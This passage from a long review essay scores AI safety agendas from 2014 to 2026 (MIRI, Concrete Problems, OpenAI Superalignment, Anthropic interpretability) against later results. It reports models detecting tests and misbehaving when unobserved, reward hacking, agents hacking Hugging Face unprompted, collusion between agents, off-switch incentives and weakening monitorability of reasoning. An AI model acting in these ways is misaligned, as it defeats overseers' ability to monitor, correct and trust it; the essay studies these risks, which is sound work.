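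Amodei and colleagues gave more space to statistical methods like this than to training on many different kinds of data, which worked best. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on 680,000 hours of varied recordings and handles noise and accents much better than earlier systems trained on one standard dataset. But it sometimes transcribes whole sentences that nobody spoke, so it still doesn't reliably detect its own failures. Waymo's cars had trouble with closed freeway lanes in 2026, which suggests that even enormous amounts of experience don't cover every situation.

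### What the agenda left out

The 2016 paper mentioned misuse only in one line of a list of related problems and in a footnote about a criminal who trains a "smart hacker" system. This was a deliberate choice because the paper was about accidents, and the researchers said they strongly supported work on security and policy. The 2015 priorities had covered AI in cyberattacks more fully.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* addresses **deception by a model that knows people are testing it** mainly in its discussion of trip wires. Amodei and colleagues warned that a capable agent might "see through" a trip wire, avoid it, and keep doing harm in less obvious ways. They correctly identified the danger but did not make it a separate research problem, which it has since become. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey of training methods for language-model agents,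 warns that models can learn to distinguish tests from real use, and that hidden bad behaviour often survives training on human feedback. The survey's main example comes from an experiment in which researchers planted the behaviour, so it shows that such behaviour can persist, but not how often it arises naturally.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives only one passing example about language models, in which a model confidently produces offensive text. It concentrates on agents that learn by trial and error from a reward, which was a reasonable choice in 2016, a few months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Amodei and colleagues said similar problems were likely to arise in other kinds of AI, and they were right. But an agent that starts with a broad knowledge of human life needs different remedies from one that starts with none. This difference is probably the main reason impact penalties found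 no practical use while learned rewards became standard.

The paper also treats reward hacking as a problem of one agent exploiting its own reward. It does not discuss whether one agent's cheating could spread to others, as happened in Vaid's experiments.

### The criticism from deployed systems

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, first presented at a workshop in 2020, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the five problems with real failures. They concluded that the agenda paid too much attention to the designer's control over a system and too little to the organisations that build and use it.

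One of their cases is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, whose safety driver had been looking at a phone. In AI safety terms, the car lacked supervision, and a technical remedy might be a better way to monitor the driver. But Uber's managers could already review what its drivers were doing and rarely did. Crash investigators criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture".

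Raji and Dobbe also describe a Texas hospital that spent $62 million over five years on IBM's Watson, a system meant to recommend cancer treatments. Watson was trained on official guidelines and published research because privacy laws prevented the use of patients' records. No doctor trusted it enough to use it on patients before the project closed. Raji and Dobbe argue that some tasks are a poor fit for machine learning, so the decision whether to use it belongs to the hospital as much as to the engineer.

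Amodei and colleagues could reply that they had openly limited their subject and had written that technical methods would not replace extensive testing or careful thought about each system. They could add that the Uber car failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and that the Tesla in another of the cases failed to distinguish a white truck from the sky. Both failures look like distributional shift, one of the two problems that Raji and Dobbe did not examine. Better perception might have prevented those deaths even at a careless company.

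That reply defends the list but doesn't answer the main criticism, which is that a safety method works only if an organisation uses it. OpenAI's cases support Raji and Dobbe on this point. In October the company disclosed four incidents from June. It had learned of three of them only in August or September, and then extended its monitoring to all training and testing of this kind. Dobbe (2025) has since made a similar criticism of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks, in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*.

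### The revised list of 2021

Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, two of the 2016 authors, helped to write a successor. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, called it a revised and expanded collection, written "with the benefit of five years of hindsight". It has four headings:

| 2021 heading | Kept from 2016 | Added or given much more space |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Unfamiliar conditions | Extreme events and deliberate attacks |
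| Monitoring | Knowing when a model is unsure | Misuse, hidden "backdoors", unexpected abilities and dishonest answers |
| Alignment | Reward hacking and side effects | Human values that are hard to define or measure |
| Systemic safety | Almost nothing | AI for cyber defence and for better decisions by institutions |

Safe exploration and scalable oversight no longer had their own headings in the 2021 agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues. Dropping the exploration heading makes sense, since the leading models of 2021 learned mainly from existing text. Dropping the oversight heading looks less wise now that people often can't check a model's work, although Hendrycks and colleagues did discuss models that deceive the people judging them.

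The new list filled most of the gaps in the old one. It discusses language models throughout. It also warns that advanced agents might learn to behave differently under observation, and compares this to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. It only partly addresses Raji and Dobbe's criticism, because its section on systemic research mostly treats machine learning as a tool for institutions and gives little attention to how AI companies should run themselves.

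Hendrycks and colleagues called the severity of AI-driven cyberattacks "speculative" in 2021, but urged people to start work on defences. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" put accidents and attacks in separate categories, and the 2021 list discussed cyberattacks mainly as the work of malicious people. The Hugging Face hack was both an accident and an attack, since nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do it.

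## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agenda of 2014

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" focused on problems that people could start experimenting on at once. Eighteen months earlier, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had instead asked what people would have to understand before anyone could safely build a machine smarter than humans. Its agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), proposed six research topics. According to a note added to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), the institute gave the agenda that title only in 2016, to distinguish it from a second agenda.

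Soares and Fallenstein gave no dates, so we can't score their timing. They thought the work would help whether superhuman AI was ten years away or a hundred. But they made two claims that we can examine. They said that the problems were tractable, meaning that they "admit immediate progress", and that people would be unable to make highly capable AI safe unless some of this theory came first.

Soares and Fallenstein began their case for theory with the limits of testing. In 2002 researchers described an automated search that was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Instead, it used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would not have revealed this. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a description of the ideal solution for general intelligence that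 engineers could then approximate, like the one Claude Shannon had given for computer chess in 1950.

| Problem | Tractable? | Needed for the AI of 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty | Yes in theory; no practical method | No |
| Decision theory | Partly; no agreed general theory | No |
| Realistic world-models | Partly; idealised agents only | No |
| Trust in a successor | Partly; full trust by proof is impossible | No; developers test new models instead |
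| Corrigibility | Partly; proofs about simplified agents | The problem is pressing, but developers don't use the theory |
| Value learning | Little progress by this route | The problem is pressing; human feedback is a partial answer |

### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

If you drop a ball into a box that has two exits and a complicated machine inside, you may not know which exit it will come out of, even with a full blueprint of the machine, because working it out takes too long. This is logical uncertainty, and ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for it. In that theory, if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. Any true mathematical statement follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a perfect reasoner must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything.

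*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) compared a more realistic reasoner to a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. As trading goes on, a slow program proves one theorem after another. The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader can make unbounded gains from bounded risk by trading at these prices. "Efficiently computable" means roughly that the trader's computing time on day *n* grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*.

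Two examples show how much follows from this.

- **Settling down.** If a price swings between 40 and 60 cents for ever, a trader can buy one share at 40, sell it at 60 and repeat. It risks 40 cents and its gains have no limit, so the criterion rules out such prices. The reasoner must eventually make up its mind.
- **Digits of π.** Suppose a tenth of the digits are 7s and there is no quick way to predict them. If the reasoner keeps pricing "the *n*th digit is a 7" at 5 cents, a trader who buys a share whenever its earlier bets have paid out gains 5 cents a time on average. The price must therefore approach 10 cents.

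Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet the criterion. Each day the program considers more traders, caps their losses and pools them into one firm. It then searches for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true.

This settled a question from the agenda in under two years. Soares and Fallenstein had asked how to assign reasonable probabilities to logical statements in a way that a program could approximate. The result settled very little about how to do this in practice, and Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power and doesn't choose what to think about. Its guarantees also hold only in the long run, so a reasoner can have absurd beliefs for the first million days and still meet the criterion.

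AI models now guess well about unproved mathematics, and prove much of it, without using a logical inductor. But logical induction has started to influence how researchers train them. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) describes training language models against bettors with limited computing power, who profit when a model's probabilities contradict one another.

### Agents that can predict each other

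In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. Suppose an AI agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. If it uses standard causal reasoning, it treats the copy's choice as fixed, so defecting looks better whether the copy cooperates (5 points instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). Both defect and get 1 point. But they run the same program and so make the same choice, which means the only possible results were 3 points each or 1 point each.

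Soares and Fallenstein also asked about a player that matches the agent's choice only 98% of the time. If the agent may rely on that figure, cooperating earns an average of 0.98 × 3 = 2.94 points, and defecting earns 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 = 1.08. This calculation is difficult to justify because the agent's choice does not cause the other player's.

The best result on this problem came out earlier in 2014, and the agenda cites it. Bárász and colleagues described FairBot, a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though they seem to be stuck, each waiting for a proof about the other. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains this with Löb's theorem from mathematical logic. The theorem is that if a formal system can prove □φ → φ, it can prove φ, where □φ means "there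 is a proof of φ".

1. Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If there is a proof of φ, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes φ true. The system can prove this, so it can prove □φ → φ.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove φ, so both FairBots cooperate.

Levine reports that researchers have since checked this kind of cooperation in Lean, with software that writes the proofs for pairs of programs. But real programs can't search for proofs forever, and how long a proof two practical FairBots must look for is still an open problem. Levine also warns that AI agents that can read one another's code could collude against the people they work for.

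Researchers have still not agreed on a general decision theory. Under functional decision theory, MIRI's own candidate, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of every copy of its decision procedure. Philosophers still dispute such theories using Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. An accurate predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends taking both, the answer causal decision theory gives. Other researchers have turned to experiments. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) measures how often two language models give the same answers, and reports that signals of similarity can lead models to cooperate.

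The agenda's topic of realistic world-models raises the related question of how an agent can learn about a world that contains it. AIXI, a standard mathematical ideal of a learner, considers every computable world but is not itself computable, so none of those worlds contains another AIXI. In 2015 Fallenstein and colleagues avoided this problem with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. It answers at random when any fixed answer would create a paradox. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses the device to construct agents that can model worlds containing agents like themselves, and *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the approach "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)". A program can approximate the oracle's answers increasingly well, but there is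 no way to tell how close it is, so this approach too is far from practical use.

### Trust in a successor

Löb's theorem helps FairBots, but it creates a problem for an agent that designs its own replacement. Suppose an agent takes only actions it can prove safe and has to decide whether to hand over to a smarter agent that follows the same rule. It can't work out everything the successor will do, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It therefore needs the general principle that any action the successor proves safe is safe.

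That principle has the form □φ → φ, where φ is "this action is safe". By Löb's theorem, an agent that can prove the principle for some action can already prove on its own that the action is safe, so the successor adds nothing. An agent that could prove the principle for every statement could also prove false statements. Soares and Fallenstein called this the Löbian obstacle.

The agenda already reported partial solutions in simplified settings. Logical inductors learn to trust their own future beliefs without a proof. In *2018 update our new research directions*, Soares (2018) reported solving the original version of the problem. He wrote that the paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually", so outsiders could not check the solution.

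Researchers working on self-improving AI in 2026 accept guarantees weaker than proof. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces proof with approximate trust over a limited period. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes a danger close to reward hacking, in which a system's true performance falls even though its goals stay the same. AI companies already face this danger because they judge each new model largely by its test scores.

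### Off switches and human values

A robot earns 10 points for finishing a task and 0 if someone switches it off first, so it gains by blocking the switch. If its designer instead gives it 20 points for being switched off, it gains by pressing the switch itself. Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher, proposed that a robot that is switched off should get exactly the points it would otherwise have expected to earn. It then has no reason to cause or prevent a shutdown, but it also has no reason to keep the switch connected, and might remove it to save a little power. An agent that accepts correction without such incentives is called corrigible.

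In 2015 Soares and colleagues listed five requirements for a corrigible agent. It should shut down when someone presses the button, not prevent the press, not cause the press, build only agents that are also corrigible, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can meet all five across a broad class of environments, including some where the agent can replace its reward with a higher one. It therefore uses several separate objectives, ranked with safety first. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a way to convert any goal into one that meets four of the requirements, and an extension that covers the requirement about building new agents. The two results probably rest on different assumptions about the agent, which would explain why they seem to contradict each other. Both are theorems about idealised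 agents, and nobody yet knows how to give a language model a goal precise enough for them to apply.

The agenda illustrates value learning with a system trained on many scenes of happy people labelled "good". The simplest rule that fits the labels might lead it to build human-shaped machines that look happy. A better system would detect that its examples never distinguish people from imitations, and would ask whether imitations also count as good.

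Language models rarely misunderstand goals so badly, but Soares and Fallenstein had already pointed out that understanding a goal is different from pursuing it. They wrote that people know evolution "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. Coding agents behave similarly when they cheat despite clear instructions.

### How the institute judged its own work

MIRI forecast its progress on each problem every year and later graded the actual progress from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). Its *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) gives the figures for 2015, 2016 and 2017.

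| Problem | Forecast | MIRI's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and world-models | 3, 5, 2 | 5, 5, 2 |
| Decision theory | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Trust in a successor | 3, 1, 1 | 3, 4, 4 |
| Error tolerance, including corrigibility | 3, 3, 1 | 1, 1, 2 |
| Value specification | 1, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 1 |

Eight of the 15 forecasts were exactly right. MIRI acknowledged, as few roadmap authors do, that its newer, broader categories made the 2016 forecasts look better than they were, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. MIRI graded its own work, so the grades don't mean much, but the pattern is informative. Progress was greatest on abstract reasoning and least on corrigibility and values, the problems closest to what a developer needs.

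The institute also kept changing its research priorities. In July 2016, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced a second agenda, on machine learning, which was to take about half of the institute's research time. That agenda, by Taylor and others (2016), covered eight areas, including how to avoid large side effects. By 2018, the institute's forecasts had no category for it except "other".

In 2017 the institute started a third programme and kept most of it secret. It hired engineers to look for an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train nearly all modern AI. Soares described the purpose of all this research as "deconfusion", or becoming able to think about a topic without talking nonsense. That may be a sensible aim for basic research, but outsiders cannot test whether it has been met.

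In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the secret project had "largely failed". He was unsure whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. His verdict did not cover the 2014 problems, on which the institute was still publishing. That work included infra-Bayesianism, a framework for reasoning when the truth may not be among an agent's hypotheses. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) has since applied it to learning agents.

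By early 2024 the institute had put policy and public communication ahead of research and was calling for an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI. That June its Agent Foundations team left. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had become pessimistic about this kind of work producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes". A reader commenting on *MIRI's June 2024 newsletter* (2024) asked why a group that wanted a pause would stop supporting research that a pause would give people time to do.

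### Whether the theory had to come first

The institute says the problems were real and time ran out. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" in a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*. The institute had warned in the agenda that people might build superintelligence from "poorly understood heuristics" before the theory was ready, so the arrival of very capable models without the theory doesn't refute the agenda. To refute it, someone would have to make a smarter-than-human system safe without the theory and show that it was safe.

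Critics doubted from the start that theory could come first. One reader commenting on *MIRI's technical research agenda* argued that safety and capability must develop together, and that even a primitive prototype helps people think about safety. Language models strengthened this objection. In a review quoted in the fundraiser discussion, Clara Collier argued that today's systems learn from human text, which carries human values and ways of thinking, yet MIRI's central argument is the same as when MIRI expected AI to be built by hand. Sabien replied that the type of AI was never central to the argument. In Sabien's view, any sufficiently powerful system would be very hard to make safe, and training makes this harder because nobody designs the system's internal workings.

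Sabien's reply defends the warning better than it defends the agenda. The danger may not depend on how engineers build AI, but the usefulness of a particular theory does. Much of the 2014 theory describes agents that have an explicit goal or act on proofs, and nobody can yet locate either kind of agent in a language model. Levine treats defining an agent's goals and beliefs as unfinished work. Developers have made useful and mostly well-behaved systems without solving the 2014 problems, but nobody knows yet whether much more powerful systems will require the theory.

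Soares and Fallenstein also chose problems that they thought people could not safely delegate to AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) supports part of this claim. It argues that AI systems doing research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe without intending to deceive them, because nobody can measure alignment directly and mistakes in automated research may be harder to spot. Mathematical theory is less exposed to this problem because models can now write proofs that a computer checks. The lack of time that discouraged MIRI in 2024 may therefore matter less. People would still have to judge whether a definition of corrigibility captures what they want from an off switch.

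## Dated targets for alignment and interpretability since 2023

MIRI's agenda and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave no dates, so neither can be judged on timing. Since 2023, two leading AI companies have set public deadlines for work on some of the same problems. OpenAI set one for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, and later two more for automating its own research. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems" and now runs Anthropic, set one for interpretability research, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal activity.

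| Target | Set | Due | In early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI solves the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence | July 2023 | July 2027 | Unsolved; very unlikely on time |
| Interpretability reliably detects most model problems | April 2025 | 2027 | Not met; unlikely on time |
| OpenAI has an automated research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | Met on a lenient reading |
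| OpenAI has an automated AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | Not due; uncertain |

### OpenAI's four-year plan

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever gave a new team four years to solve the core problems. They expected people to be unable to judge systems much smarter than themselves, so training on human feedback would no longer work. They therefore planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and use huge amounts of computing power to have it do much of the remaining work. They would align this first researcher in three steps:

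1. Train it with AI systems that help people evaluate difficult work, and study how it behaves on tasks that people can't supervise.
2. Search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal activity.
3. Train some models to be misaligned on purpose, and confirm that these methods catch the worst cases.

In a footnote, OpenAI wrote that solving the problem would include producing evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. OpenAI effectively chose a judge in advance, but did not define who belongs to that community or how many of its members have to agree.

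OpenAI also promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" in July 2023, spread over the four years. That is less than a fifth of everything the company would use in that time. If the total came to ten times the July 2023 amount, the effort's share would be 2%.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

The team published its best-known result in December 2023, in a paper led by Collin Burns. People who supervise a superintelligence will be weaker than it is. Nobody could test this situation directly, so the researchers used a small model to supervise a large one.

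They first trained a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, on correct answers to a task. It then labelled new examples, making many mistakes, and the researchers trained GPT-4 on those labels. For comparison, they also trained GPT-4 on correct answers. Their measure was the fraction of the performance gap that GPT-4 recovered:

(GPT-4 with weak labels − small model) / (GPT-4 with correct answers − small model)

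Suppose the small model scores 60%, and GPT-4 scores 80% when trained on correct answers and 70% when trained on the small model's labels. With those labels, GPT-4 has recovered (70 − 60)/(80 − 60), or half the gap.

The team typically found a figure of about half on language tasks. GPT-4 did not simply copy its supervisor's mistakes, because it already knew a good deal about the tasks. The team then changed the training to reward GPT-4 for keeping to its own confident answers when they conflicted with the labels, which raised the figure to nearly 80%.

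The result was much worse on the task closest to practical alignment, predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer. Simple training on weak labels usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on that task. Rewarding confidence is also risky because it helps only if the stronger model is usually right when it disagrees with the weak labels. If a superintelligence disagreed with people about what they want, rewarding its confidence would make it harder to correct.

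The researchers acknowledged two other differences between their experiment and the real problem. A superhuman model may be very good at imitating human errors, whereas GPT-4 was not especially good at imitating a small model's errors. GPT-4 had also learned from text by people who could do the tasks well, but a superhuman model would have no superhuman text to learn from. The study was a useful start on one part of the plan's first step, but it did not test whether a model might deliberately mislead its supervisor.

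### The end of the team

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved their Superalignment team about ten months into its four-year schedule. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had prioritized products over safety. Fortune reported that the team never received the 20% of OpenAI's computing power it had been promised.

The target remained in place after the team ended, because OpenAI had set it for the whole company and expected many groups to contribute. Seven months before the deadline, the company is not close to meeting its own test. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it did not yet know how to reach fully automated AI research safely. It now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eight months after the deadline for a similar system to help solve alignment.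 An automated researcher that works only on alignment might come sooner, but OpenAI has given no separate date for one.

The 2023 announcement's approach has held up better than its schedule. Companies now use AI to help evaluate other AI, search automatically for bad behaviour, and test their methods on deliberately misaligned models. The announcement also warned that models might one day detect and undermine supervision during training, a possibility few people outside the field took seriously then.

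### The research intern and the automated researcher

OpenAI announced in autumn 2025 that it wanted an automated research intern by September 2026. In a post that September, it said it had met the goal. It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The figures support a weaker claim than that definition suggests. In November, a second OpenAI post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents finished delegated tasks without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the estimates.

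| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

A month after OpenAI declared success, its agents still failed to finish about two-thirds of day-long tasks on their own. In the six months before the September post, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. The definition allows for human direction, though, and human interns need help too. OpenAI met the goal on time if an intern is a system that can sometimes do several days' work with help, but not if it has to do such work dependably.

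Success also depended heavily on the kind of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models.

The rise since March is hard to interpret because the mix of tasks changed. If agents always succeed on 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, their overall success rate is 24% when a tenth of the tasks are easy and 46% when 65% are. The rate could therefore rise because researchers learned what to delegate, even if the agents were no better. This could explain part of the rise, but it can't explain all of it, since the length of task that models complete on independent tests also grew quickly in 2026.

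Other evidence suggests that AI is speeding up research. The independent evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI points out that this was not a controlled experiment and that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

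OpenAI has fifteen months left to build the automated researcher. If the odds of success in both groups of tasks kept growing as they did from March to October, agents would finish about 92% of the tasks unaided by March 2028. This is a rough extrapolation from two points, and it covers only tasks that a researcher has already chosen and described. In September, high-level planning was still a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents produced. Its researchers told interviewers that agents had poor research judgement, and that people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about. They also said the company's coding agent had helped generate key insights for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, so agents may be getting better at this too.

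OpenAI might also decide to slow down. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security and monitoring. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, had called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. If the automated researcher arrives late, it could therefore be because OpenAI acted on its own warnings, and a scorer who looked only at the date would miss this.

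### Reading a model's written reasoning

People can't check everything that thousands of agents do, so companies use a second AI model to review the agents' reasoning and actions. Many models now write out their reasoning before they act, as OpenAI's agent did in the hospital data case.

The early agendas hardly mention reading a model's written reasoning, because the systems of the time didn't produce any. An agent that learned to play video games in 2016 produced only moves. Language models changed this because they solve hard problems better when they write out intermediate steps, which they can then use in later ones. OpenAI's 2023 plan did not list written reasoning among its methods either, but it became one of the most useful safety tools, largely as a by-product of making models more capable.

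Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if the important reasoning appears in the text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, defines "monitorability" in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell, from the available evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

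One reason is that models need to write down less of their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and skill at mathematics may not carry over to planning something harmful.

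AISI also found that recent models are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when a tester asks them to, but it gave no figures for how often they do this unprompted. Some models also behave differently when they are being monitored. Companies have seen similar changes. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

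In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. AISI also stresses that alignment is not solved, so people need to be able to see what agents are doing and investigate when something goes wrong. If written reasoning becomes less informative, they will have to rely more on the model's internal activity.

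### The 2027 target for interpretability

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet strongly that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models, an "MRI for AI", within five to ten years. The two statements describe much the same ability, so 2027 looks like an ambition and 2030 to 2035 like his actual forecast. He wanted the earlier date because he thought extremely powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027.

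The approach was to find the concepts a model uses and trace how they affect one another. A neural network represents its input as long lists of numbers, with one number for each artificial neuron. Most neurons respond to many concepts, although researchers had at first hoped that each would stand for only one.

A network with two neurons shows why. Suppose it has to represent three concepts, and gives each a pair of values:

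| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

You can check for a concept by multiplying each of the network's two values by the concept's corresponding value and adding the results. If only A is present, this gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so the network can find the right answer by ignoring negative results. If A and B are both present, each scores only about 0.5, so the arrangement works well only when few concepts occur together. Neuron 1 also responds to all three concepts, so its value alone doesn't show which one is present. This arrangement is called superposition.

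To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the original activity by adding together a few patterns from a very long list. Training minimises

(error in the rebuilt activity)² + *λ* × (total strength of the patterns used)

where *λ* sets how strongly the method favours using few patterns. Many of the resulting patterns, called features, match ideas that people recognise. Anthropic found more than 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers strengthened it, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which showed that the feature affected its behaviour.

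Researchers then traced how features connect in what they call circuits. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". Anthropic also ran an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools.

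These were substantial results for a young field, but they covered very little of any model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts, so 30 million concepts would be only 3% of the total. Researchers had traced only a few circuits by hand, and he expected there to be millions.

Finding every feature might not be enough. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that features must share limited space in the network, so a strong connection can link two features that never occur together. Such a connection appears to do something but is useless or even harmful to the model's performance. They studied this in a one-layer model, which indicates how far researchers still are from reading a leading model like a computer program.

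In early 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than basic classifiers at detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar data. That December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems where it could measure its progress.

### Anthropic changes its priorities

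Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that the team had historically aimed to understand neural networks fully, but now favoured work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. The company also needed to investigate real misbehaviour, and Lindsey was concerned that reading models' outputs and written reasoning would catch less of it in future.

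A partial interpretability tool proved useful in 2025. The rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests fell to zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Lindsey's team found the internal pattern associated with recognising a test and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time, as Nanda and colleagues recount. The correction was only partial, so the true rate may not be 8%, but the result showed that it was not zero.

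*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newer tools, which translates a model's internal activity directly into words. The method starts with two copies of a model. One describes a piece of internal activity in text, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry useful information.

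In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. AI agents that used the method were also better than others at diagnosing a deliberately misaligned model. But training never directly rewards a description for being true, and a readable description can still be wrong, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods.

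Another approach is the probe, a small classifier that detects one known pattern in a model's activity. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking quickly enough to use while a model is running. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a financial interest in the result. A probe for one problem also provides little evidence about the others.

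Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey's team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which is strong evidence that the company has not met Amodei's target. It has less than four weeks left if "by 2027" means before the year begins, or almost thirteen months if it means by the end of the year, but some of the work the team now favours may not produce useful results until mid-2028.

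Even then, "most model problems" will be hard to score, because nobody can count undiscovered problems. Anthropic has set a more testable goal elsewhere. In February 2026 it gave itself until January 2027 to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to at least match the combined results of everyone in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic expressed "moderate confidence" of success and said how it would make the comparison. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic completed the goal in October, almost three months early, although the company judged the result itself. In a similar test for interpretability, outsiders would plant varied faults in a model, then count how many Anthropic's tools find and how often the tools report faults that aren't there.

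## What the cases have in common and where they differ

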